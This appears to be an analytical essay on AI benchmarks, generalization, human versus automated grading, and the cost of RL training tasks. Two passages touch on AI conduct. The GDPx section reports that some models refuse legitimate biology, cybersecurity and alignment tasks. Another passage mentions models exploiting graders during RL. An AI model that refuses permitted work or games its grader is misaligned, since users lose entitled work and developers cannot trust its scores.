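Other studies found a stronger common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found 90%, but for only 19 models and five older benchmarks. These percentages depend on the choice of models and benchmarks, so they can't settle how general AI abilities are. Even in the study that found 90%, scores on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, had a correlation of only 0.04 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard knowledge test.

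Analyses also differ in how many factors they find. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an early analysis of 29 models that found three separate abilities, and another analysis in which a single general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Specialised abilities can also appear within a single exam. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), most subjects lay close to a general trait, while college and high-school mathematics and physics departed from it most clearly. Mathematics also stands out in Epoch's second component, although that analysis uses a different method.

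### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1

Epoch now publishes separate ratings for mathematics and software engineering. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates the model's capability from the benchmarks in one domain. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 has the mathematics results Epoch would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160.

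In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra has the highest general ECI at 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 162. Astra's mathematics score of 170 was a record, but its software engineering score of 164 is below Fable 5.1's 167. OpenAI nevertheless calls Astra state-of-the-art on software engineering in its announcement, which shows how much the ranking depends on the choice of tests.

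Differences of 2 or 3 points are weak evidence that one model is better than another. Suppose, for illustration, that every rating has a 90% interval of 2 points on either side. Each rating then has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the difference between two independent ratings has one of about 1.7. Astra's overall lead of 2 points would be 1.2 standard errors, and Fable's 3-point lead in software would be 1.7 standard errors. Domain ratings may well be less certain, because they use fewer benchmarks and Epoch requires only two. Barry's method allows a better comparison than these calculations, because an analyst can count how often one model leads the other across all the plausible fits.

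The differences are also small when converted to benchmark scores. Near the middle of the score range on a benchmark with a slope of 0.10, one ECI point corresponds to 2.5 percentage points. Astra's overall lead is therefore about 5 percentage points on such a test, and changing the harness can shift a score by more than that.

Another problem with Astra's record in mathematics is that at least one of the hardest tests is close to saturated. *A benchmark is a sensor* treats each score as a measurement of the ECI with its own error. It estimates that a score of 50% on the private part of FrontierMath Tier 4 implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, and 95% implies 176 ± 4. OpenAI reports 98% for Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4, which the same formula would convert to roughly 181 ± 10. That error is probably too large, because the formula assumes that scores scatter as much near 100% as near 50%. Epoch's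 method assumes that the scatter shrinks, which would reduce the error to about 3 points, still four times the error at 50%.

Comparisons from outside Epoch don't settle the order either. *Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 Capabilities* lists a score of 162.0 for the new generation on Anthropic's own version of the index, 2 points below Epoch's figure for Fable 5.1. The two versions may use different benchmarks and scaling, but the gap is as large as Astra's overall lead. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Fable 5.1 in Claude Code and found that Astra reached the same score at about 40% lower cost.

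The evidence for specialization is better, because it comes from many releases. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better in software, and worse in mathematics, than their general ECI would suggest. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues' *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) found that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, led their new benchmark overall but did badly at software engineering. So it is reasonable to believe that Claude models are relatively strong in software and recent OpenAI models relatively weak in it. It remains unclear whether Astra or Fable 5.1 was the better model overall.

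A profile like this shows where a model is strong, but not which training stage made it strong. OpenAI credits Astra to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, so its 4-point gain over Sol could have come from any of them.

### One ability or many

Burnham offers two explanations for the large common factor. In what he calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so raising that ability makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, and developers work on all those abilities at once.

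AI systems have made both specialised and general gains. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else, while early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Correlations between benchmark scores can't distinguish a general improvement from several specialised ones made at the same time. A developer's last three models might score 40%, 50% and 60% on a coding test and 30%, 45% and 60% on a legal one. Each model may have had a better base, which helped with both subjects, or the developer may have bought more practice tasks from programmers and lawyers each year. The scores would be perfectly correlated in either case. More benchmarks or a more elaborate factor analysis would only describe the same pattern in greater detail.

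A change in investment would separate the two explanations. If the developer stopped buying legal tasks and the legal score kept rising with the coding score, a shared ability would be the better explanation. Outsiders rarely see such a change, but they can compare companies as a rough substitute. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without additional investment. Burnham takes this as a little evidence that the abilities are separate.

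He is more persuaded by developers' spending on specialized data, including RL environments for particular industries. Paying for each industry would make little sense if one ability covered them all. But this evidence isn't decisive, because developers might buy the data and still get excellent transfer from it. The recent narrowing of Claude's gap in mathematics is equally ambiguous. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both came within a point of their general ECI, either because Anthropic began to invest in mathematics or because other improvements carried over.

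The equal-practice experiments are evidence for a shared ability. In Zhang and colleagues' study, giving every model the same preparation made rankings on different benchmarks more alike. It should have made them less alike if benchmarks agreed mainly because developers prepare their models for all of them. However, the models in that study varied widely in size, which makes agreement more likely.

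A mixture of the two explanations fits the evidence better than either alone. Differences in scale and pretraining seem to affect most tasks, while in the controlled transfer experiments agentic training helped mainly with other agentic work. So the common factor could be real and still include a good deal of skill that developers trained separately.

### Why the index inherits the problem

In the worked example, the excess appeared because the developer had trained for one of the four tests. If it had trained equally hard for all four, every score could have fitted a capability of 167, and terminal work would no longer have stood out. The method therefore detects uneven targeting, but if a developer prepares its model for every benchmark in the index, the general rating rises and no excess appears.

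Targeting is just as hard to detect when the whole industry does it. When every company trains for the same benchmark, all the new models score higher on it, and the calculation treats the benchmark as easier than it otherwise would. Domain ratings don't help, because Epoch scales each domain to improve at the same overall pace as the general index. They can show that one company's models have moved ahead in software, but not that the whole industry has improved faster at software than at other things.

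The choice of benchmarks matters for a similar reason. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would almost double its weight, even though the questions stay the same. An index with five similar coding tests therefore counts much the same skill five times, which makes a model that specialises in coding look more general than it is.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the ECI overestimates models whose developers optimize for benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, in which case the gap between open-weight and closed models is larger than the index shows. Epoch runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, which limits selective reporting but doesn't prevent developers from training for the tests.

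What counts as general also changes over time. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that "every benchmark is a product of a particular era". People design a benchmark to separate the models of the day, developers improve on it until the scores stop being informative, and people move on to other benchmarks. The paper divides the history of language models into early scaling, reasoning and agentic eras. Its tests for the first era include school mathematics, trivia and single-function programs, while agentic tests now include repairs to whole repositories.

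Cloutier and colleagues respond by giving each era its own benchmarks, whereas Ho and colleagues join them into one long series. The joined series is useful because it continues after individual benchmarks saturate. But if each era's benchmarks reflect what developers were competing on, a steady rise may partly measure how well they pursued changing goals. This matters less for two consecutive releases, which usually belong to the same era. Even then, part of both models' general ratings may come from preparation for that era's tests.

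### A benchmark nobody has trained for

Burnham proposes testing the two explanations with an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual. If one ability drives all benchmark scores, models with a high ECI should do well on it even though no developer prepared for it. If developers train for each ability separately, the ECI should predict the results poorly.

He also names two obstacles. Outsiders don't know what was in a model's training data, so they don't know which tasks are unusual for it. A puzzle that looks strange to a person may resemble thousands of tasks the model trained on. There is probably also a selection effect, because benchmarks that the best models fail tend to attract attention. A survey of well-known unusual benchmarks would then make abilities look more separate than they are.

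Some existing benchmarks come close to the proposal. ARC-AGI-3 puts models into interactive games whose rules they have to discover, and OpenAI reports 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. That is impressive if the games were unfamiliar to the model. But the ARC series is famous, and OpenAI features the result in its announcement, so outsiders can't assume that the company did no related training. With a score of 99.9%, the benchmark also can't show whether stronger models do better.

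GDPx, the benchmark from Kan and colleagues, is newer and covers subjects that few other tests include, such as chip design, quantitative trading and materials science. Its leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, is also one of the two models that top the ECI, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, as we would expect if the two benchmarks measured a shared ability. But Kan and colleagues deliberately chose the fields where frontier AI is most valuable, which are also where developers have the most reason to buy training data. The tests of basic cognitive tasks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* are a more promising direction, because companies have little commercial reason to train for them.

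A proper attempt would start with several unusual tasks, chosen before any model has tried them, and a commitment to publish the results whatever they are. The evaluator would run models released within a few months of each other, so that release dates don't create the correlation. The tasks would need a wide range of difficulty and enough repetitions to give stable scores, because noise can make a correlation look weak. The evaluator would also need many models, because with only 20, a measured correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.9. The tasks would have to stay private, or developers could soon start training for them.

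## Compare scores with open-ended and everyday work

A benchmark can be private and unlike anything in a model's training data but still be graded by a program, as the training tasks are. Agentic RL needs a reward for each of many thousands of attempts, so developers prefer tasks that software can check easily. Benchmark designers also prefer such tasks because they are easy to grade. If agentic RL helps most where grading is automatic, benchmark scores will rise faster than the quality of work that only a person can judge.

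Epoch AI found some sign of this when it detected faster progress on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers have worked hardest and a program can check the answer. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which gives models no outside tools, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models and could easily have missed one. A more direct test is to have both a program and people grade the same work.

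### The same code graded by tests and by people

METR's *Research Update* (2025) made this comparison using 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Each had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working in a basic harness, passed the original developers' tests in 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points). METR's researchers then read 15 of its patches and judged that none could be merged into the project's code without substantial further work.

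Four of those patches had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each one, about a third of the time the original work had taken. However, the sample is tiny. Even if half of all passing patches were good enough to merge, there would be a one in 16 chance that a random sample of four contained none of them. The reviewers also weren't maintainers of the projects, and they knew that an AI had written the code.

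METR (2026) fixed these problems in a larger study of SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 issues. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of these human patches, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. It counted patches that failed the tests as rejected, after a check of 27 issues turned up only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. On this corrected scale, the models scored 24.2 points lower with maintainers than with the automatic grader (standard error 2.7).

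That standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% acceptance rate for human patches, which comes from only 47 patches and has a standard error of about 7 points. METR's gap was 34.9 points before the correction and 24.2 after it, which implies that the models averaged about 58% on the tests and 23% with maintainers before the correction. If the true acceptance rate for human patches were 54%, two standard errors lower, the corrected gap would still be about 16 points.

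Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review, so METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The maintainers rejected some patches because they broke something or didn't fix the bug, and others for style. Better instructions would probably have prevented many of the style problems.

When explaining a gain, whether the gap between automatic and human grading grows matters more than its size. If human review took 24 points off every model's score, a new model's lead over an old one would be the same under both kinds of grading. METR estimates that acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score (standard error 5.5), and calls this weak evidence. Among only the models that led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year (standard error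 12.1). The gap widened by 21 points a year on the Sphinx project and seemed to narrow on scikit-learn.

A trend is hard to see from one release to the next. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many more patches passed the tests, but most of the new passes had poor code quality, so the share that maintainers would merge hardly rose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality. Whether the gain appears to be mainly in the automatic score or in code quality therefore depends on which two releases are compared.

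### Tasks that no program can grade

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR evaluated public models on work relevant to AI research. Much of this work has checkable answers, and METR summarizes those results as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon still doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached several days of human work.

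METR's estimate of the doubling time is more certain than its estimates of the horizons themselves, because the human times in its new task set are mostly estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the horizons with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

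METR also added a few tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers rated the designs. A year earlier, every model had been "clearly below the bar", but Claude Opus 5.5 was now rated "borderline above the bar". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that the staff still found none of the designs useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

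These results are consistent with steady improvement. Suppose a researcher would use only designs that score at least 8 out of 10, and three successive models produce designs that score 3, 5 and 7. None of these designs is usable, so a fourth model that reaches 8 looks like a sudden breakthrough. Asking only whether a design is useful can hide progress that a graded scale would show, so it helps to collect both measures.

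METR's results support the conclusion that models have improved both at work that is easy to judge and at work that is hard to judge, and are still clearly weaker where judgment matters. They don't establish Faisal's stronger conclusion that AI is improving far more slowly at work that is hard to judge, because nobody knows how many doublings of the time horizon correspond to a move from clearly below a standard to just above it.

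Developers' internal data suggest that models perform much worse on everyday work than on benchmarks. In the same week, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees give them than on METR's original task set. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while the benchmark-based estimates were roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

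Part of that difference may come from the tasks and the way the horizons were estimated, rather than from the models. An employee's request often depends on earlier decisions that the model has never seen, while a benchmark task has to include everything needed to solve it. Naam also estimated the longer horizons from the models' ECI scores instead of giving the models METR's tasks. OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts, which fits a widening gap. The slower growth could also mean employees began handing over vaguer and harder work once they trusted the models more.

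### Best performance and dependable performance

Failures also matter more often in everyday work than on benchmarks. A model that sometimes fails at a task it can do will still earn a high average score, and a nearly perfect one if the evaluator counts the best of several attempts. Pass^k instead measures the chance that all k attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass^k equals p^k.

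| Success per attempt | At least one success in four attempts | Four successes in four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.8% | 41% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 66% |
| 97% | Over 99.99% | 89% |
| 99% | Over 99.99% | 96% |

An upgrade from 90% to 97% is a 7-point gain on an ordinary benchmark. It makes no visible difference in the middle column but adds 23 points in the last, which is the relevant column for someone who wants to stop checking a model's work.

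*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built at Google around this measure. Its 544 questions are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. They are grouped into 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout. To get credit for consistency, a model has to answer correctly across repeated attempts and across variants. The variants matter because a model that recognizes a familiar puzzle without working it out can answer the same wording correctly every time, then fail when a detail changes.

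*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports results for 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try, and within four tries they had at least one success in every question family. When the exam required consistency, they averaged 85.8%, and the highest score was 92.4%, by GPT-6.2 Astra. The weakest model's family score was 80 points lower for dependable performance than for its best performance. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, where longer reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

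These failure rates don't apply to ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so the exam concentrates on known weak spots. One of the five was GPT-5.5, so questions that were unusually hard for GPT-5.5 were more likely to be kept. Its successor's lead will therefore tend to be larger on these questions than on easy questions chosen at random.

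The exam still helps separate agentic gains from general ones, because its questions need one answer and no tools. A new model trained mainly on terminal work has had little direct practice with such questions. If it becomes more consistent on them too, the improvement extends well beyond the tasks in its agentic training.

### Why useful work might lag behind scores

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, offered an explanation for the gap between scores and everyday work in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Pretraining uses nearly all the text a developer can get, so the developer has little to choose. For RL, developers have to choose which tasks to build, and teams that want good results on release day take ideas from the evaluations. Scores then rise because the training tasks resemble the evaluations. Sutskever added that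 this explains the gap only if models also generalize poorly. If they generalized well, training on those tasks would make them better at everything else too, and nobody would notice a gap.

The evidence supports the first part of the argument more clearly than the second. Surge AI and NVIDIA both trained models on material much like the SWE-bench tasks. But training on office tasks also improved software work, which is hard to explain if the models learned only a narrow skill. Knowledge and reasoning scores changed much less. Sutskever's explanation therefore seems more plausible for differences between agentic and non-agentic work than for differences among agentic tasks.

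*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Its evidence includes a test in which frontier agents carried out AI research and wrote papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. This shows a wide gap at one point in time, but showing that the gap is growing would require a comparison with earlier models. On METR's evaluation-design task, the newest models did better than those of a year before, which is slightly reassuring. The gap could still be growing, though, if performance on verifiable tasks is improving faster.

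Slow adoption is the main rival explanation. A model may be as useful as its scores suggest and still have little effect on output, because companies need time to reorganize around it. Kapoor and colleagues themselves expect the speed of human and organizational change to determine how quickly AI has an effect. In their example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which also took time to transform economies.

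Slow adoption and weak generalization predict different results when people judge the work directly. The maintainers in METR's study only had to read a patch and decide whether to accept it. There was still a gap of 24 points, even though no company had to retrain staff or change a procedure. Slow adoption can't explain that gap, but it remains a good explanation for modest effects on a whole company or economy. Weak economic figures are therefore poor evidence that benchmark gains don't generalize.

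There is also direct evidence that newer models help people more. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot, but its design avoids the biggest problem with user surveys, which is that users may expect a new model to be better. Its weakness for the present purpose is that script speed is easy to measure, so the practical gain it shows is on exactly the kind of work that RL can reward.

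*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3) as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI doing research was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. If so, the models are doing valuable work that goes well beyond passing tests. But readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

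Developers are also extending RL to work that no simple program can check, which may narrow the gap. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes training for finance, law, consulting and operations, with a separate list of criteria for each task. A judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the marks add up to the reward.

The hard part is wording the criteria. One task requires a memo telling a company's board which decisions it can approve now and which must wait for its lawyers. A criterion that requires particular phrases would reject correct memos that are worded differently, while one that requires only "a useful forecast update" would accept memos that don't mention the lawyers. The task's criterion specifies which decisions belong in each group and allows any wording.

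The company's model scored an average of 4.1 points higher than its open base model across six knowledge-work benchmarks. The company is reporting on its own product, and if those benchmarks also reward meeting a list of criteria, part of the gain may come from getting better at satisfying such lists. Still, the result weakens the argument that RL can only help with tasks like mathematics and programming.

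### GDPx and unfamiliar subjects

*GDPx* shows how rankings can change outside the familiar benchmarks. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) worked with 14 specialist data companies to produce its 206 tasks in 11 fields. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%, which leaves plenty of room to tell later models apart.

Different models led in different fields. Opus 5.5 led in quantitative trading, hardware design and chip design. GPT-6 Astra, which had led the ECI when it came out, led in materials science and in tasks about automating AI research. Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology and, narrowly, in software engineering. In finance and law, nearly every model scored zero. The average field has only about 19 tasks, so a single task may decide a narrow lead.

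By late November several new models had come out, and the ranking also differed from popular opinion. Kan and colleagues put Google's Gemini 4 Neon sixth, with 10.1%, though some users were calling it the best model in the world. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%. If each task counts as a pass or a fail, Astra's lead over Fable is less than one standard error and could easily be chance. Its lead over Neon is about 2.7 standard errors, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

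Kan and colleagues think that users online were judging how pleasant a model is to work with, because few users have problems hard enough to show what the best models can do. They call OpenAI's newest models extremely unpleasant and blame very heavy RL combined with poor examples for supervised fine-tuning. They are guessing about the training from outside OpenAI, but if they are right, the same training could raise scores on hard tasks and make a model worse for daily use, so a buyer would need to measure both.

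Refusals also complicate the ranking. Safety filters stop some models from attempting tasks in biology, cybersecurity and alignment, and the main leaderboard counts each refusal as a failure. Neon had the best biology score of the late November models, probably because the other models refused more often. Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking that excludes these three fields. The second ranking is a better measure of ability, though the main one is more useful to a biologist who needs the work done. Kan and colleagues also report that the launch ranking matched their impressions of the models, but this is weak support for the ranking because they knew which model was which.

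### How to run a small private test

Someone choosing between an old and a new model for particular work can avoid many of these problems by testing both on that work. Hong did this at Epoch AI with six models and real tasks from the organization's own staff. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI. A smaller version, with about 30 tasks, is within reach of most teams:

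1. Take the tasks from recent, unpublished work, in the order in which they came up. Include some that a program could check and some that need judgment. Give each task the background a new colleague would get.
2. Write down what an acceptable result must contain before running either model. The criteria should leave room for good answers that nobody expected.
3. Run both models afresh in the same harness, with the same tools, time limit and token budget. Use an account whose terms keep the provider from training on the material, or the test can't serve again.
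4. Add finished human work for some of the tasks, as METR did. If graders reject a third of it, they will reject good work from the models as well.
5. Remove names and other giveaways, shuffle the results, and give them to people who do this kind of work. Ask whether they would accept each result, how many minutes it would take to fix, and which of the two they prefer.
6. Ask the graders to guess which model produced each result. Models have recognizable styles, and if the guesses are mostly right, the grading wasn't really blind.

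Choosing tasks that the old model recently failed, which are the ones people remember, can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose the old model has a 50% chance of solving each of 40 tasks. If it tries each task once, it will fail about 20. A new model of the same ability would then solve about 10 of those 20, so the score would appear to rise from 0% to 50%. Running the old model again removes this false gain, but the chosen tasks will still be relatively hard for the old model.

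Thirty tasks are enough to detect a large difference. Suppose the graders prefer the new model on 15 tasks, prefer the old one on 5, and have no preference on the other 10. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time. A split of 12 to 8 would be almost no evidence of a difference, because equally good models would produce one at least that uneven about half the time.

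The test is too small to show whether the gain is larger on checkable tasks than on the rest. With 15 tasks of each kind, that comparison combines four scores near 50%, and its standard error is about 26 points if the results are independent. Even with 100 tasks of each kind, the error would be about 10 points. Recording the minutes of repair each result needs gives more information than a yes or no, because it also shows whether a model is getting closer to acceptable work. Repeating the most important tasks four times per model shows how often a model gets a task right on all four attempts.

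A team with more people can copy METR's randomized design by randomly assigning each person to the old or the new model for the same job. This measures how long people take to get an acceptable result, including the time they spend correcting the model, which is closer to how most of them use it than having the model make a single attempt without help.

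## Work out what the source of a gain implies for forecasts

A private test helps a team choose between existing models. To predict how later models will perform, a forecaster also needs to know where the latest gain came from, because the same rise in score under the same test conditions supports different forecasts depending on its main source.

| Main source | Where to expect further gains | What limits them | What would count against this explanation |
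|---|---|---|---|
| A better base model | Many areas, including ones nobody trained for | Data and computing for pretraining | No improvement on unfamiliar tasks that need no tools |
| Targeted RL | Areas where developers can build tasks and grade the results | The cost of tasks and training in each area | An equal improvement in areas without training tasks |
| Working habits that transfer | Other work with clear requirements and checkable results | Missing knowledge, and the fact that a model can learn to check its work only once | No improvement on agentic tasks from a new domain |

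If targeted RL is the main source, a developer's purchases of training tasks help predict its next gains. Kourabi and Patel directly attribute the better spreadsheets and slides that AI companies advertise to additional RL. Barber and Denain, who consulted 18 people at AI developers and environment startups for Epoch AI's newsletter, found growing demand for tasks based on office workflows, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. Some of those people thought demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking. But GPT-6 Astra later set a record in mathematics. That fits a general improvement, although OpenAI could also have written its own mathematics tasks.

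*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) illustrates the case in between. It compares RL on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with RL on 20,000 synthetic problems from four kinds of environment, using a small Llama model. It reports that the synthetic set improved mathematics more, although neither set contained problems from the mathematics tests. Variety may not be the cause, because the synthetic problems also differed in type from the contest problems, and some gave practice in forms of logical inference. If variety does help, each area a developer adds reduces the training needed for the next.

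### The supply and price of training tasks

If targeted RL explains the gain, the forecast depends partly on budget. Barber and Denain's sources say most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, and a few complex software tasks cost around $20,000. Computer-use tasks also need a simulated application. A copy of a website costs about $20,000 and a detailed replica of a product like Slack about $300,000, though one copy can support hundreds of tasks.

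Training on a task can cost more than buying it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume that a model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens:

64 × 500,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $480

A developer that uses the task in five training runs spends $2,400 on computing. Mechanize, which sells such tasks, concludes that developers should pay thousands of dollars for a good task rather than waste that computing on a poor one. The $15 is what customers pay, which is probably more than the developer's own cost.

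At $1,000 per task plus $2,400 of computing, an area with 2,000 tasks costs roughly $6.8 million, and a thousand such areas cost $6.8 billion. A large developer could afford that, since Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. With 25,000 tasks per area, about as many as DeepSeek used for coding in V3.2, a thousand areas would cost $85 billion. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how many tasks an area needs, which nobody outside the companies knows.

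It is harder to buy good tasks than to buy many of them. Barber and Denain's sources named quality control as the main bottleneck, because stopping models from exploiting a grader takes many rounds of revision. Developers also have to keep buying harder tasks as their models improve. One source suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

Better environments may not speed up progress. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) argues that they already helped produce the existing trend, along with many other advances that each felt important to the people working on them. A forecaster who extends the trend and then adds extra progress for better environments would count their effect twice. Redwood Research allowed for exceptions, such as a sudden breakthrough in using AI to build environments, but expected that effect to grow gradually.

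### The computing cost of RL

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* argued in October 2025 that the period in which RL could be scaled up cheaply was nearly over. The argument starts from two graphs of accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition, which OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much compute at test time, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much compute for RL. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times as much compute.

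Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. By earlier estimates, such a step is equivalent to using about 1,000 times as much compute at test time, or three factors of ten. If RL needs twice as many, matching one step takes 1,000,000 times as much RL compute.

This is likely because RL gives a model little to learn from. In pretraining, the model receives a correction at every token. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that an agent may write a million tokens during a hard task and then receive only a pass or fail, which carries at most one bit of information.

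RL nevertheless gave good gains for little additional compute at first, because developers started with so little RL. In the table, RL is assumed to start at 1% of the compute used for pretraining.

| RL compute, relative to pretraining | Total training compute, relative to pretraining | Increase in the total from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.09 times |
| 100% | 2.00 | 1.8 times |
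| 1,000% | 11.00 | 5.5 times |

Each row has ten times as much RL as the one above it. Ord estimates that each tenfold increase helps as much as letting the model reason about three times as long. The last increase costs far more than the others, so a forecaster who extends the early gains in a straight line is assuming that developers can keep paying for tenfold increases.

Epoch AI's main objection to Ord, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), is that the evidence is thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of its charts, and Ord read the slopes from a few points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one study, at much smaller scales, an improved RL method gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in compute as a common one. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while RL was a small part of its training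 costs.

The reply also disputes how long the higher cost of running these models will last. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. GPT-5.2 has a higher price per token, so the cost fell about threefold over those eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, though it warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones may do better on benchmarks than in use.

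Growing budgets make a slowdown in RL more likely than a halt. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. At those rates and constant prices, a budget takes 15 to 19 months to grow 5.5-fold, enough for the last row of the table. Cheaper computing would shorten that time, and using more of the budget to serve customers would lengthen it.

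Ord also suggested that developers might have lost the ability to turn more computing into more intelligence, because pretraining had stalled as well. That part of the argument is out of date, because OpenAI's base models began improving quickly again in 2026. GPT-6 Astra's general rating is 16 points above GPT-5's, but better pretraining could account for much of the rise, so it doesn't refute Ord's estimate for RL.

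### Whether covering enough tasks produces broad competence

A model might become useful across most of the economy without generalizing deeply. A developer could find a valuable skill that its models lack, build tasks for it, include them in the next training run, and repeat this for thousands of skills. The model would learn each one far less efficiently than a person does, but the developer would pay for the training once and could then sell the skill to every customer. Progress would speed up if each new skill needed fewer tasks than the last, or if AI helped build them.

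The podcaster Dwarkesh (2025) thinks this strategy contradicts the belief that human-level AI is close. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job, there is no point in teaching them spreadsheets and web browsing in advance, and if they won't, human-level AI isn't imminent. This is a good reason not to treat purchases of RL environments as a sign that general learning is near. It is a weaker argument against the strategy itself, because a skill that a developer can sell for two years may repay its cost even if later models learn it on their own.

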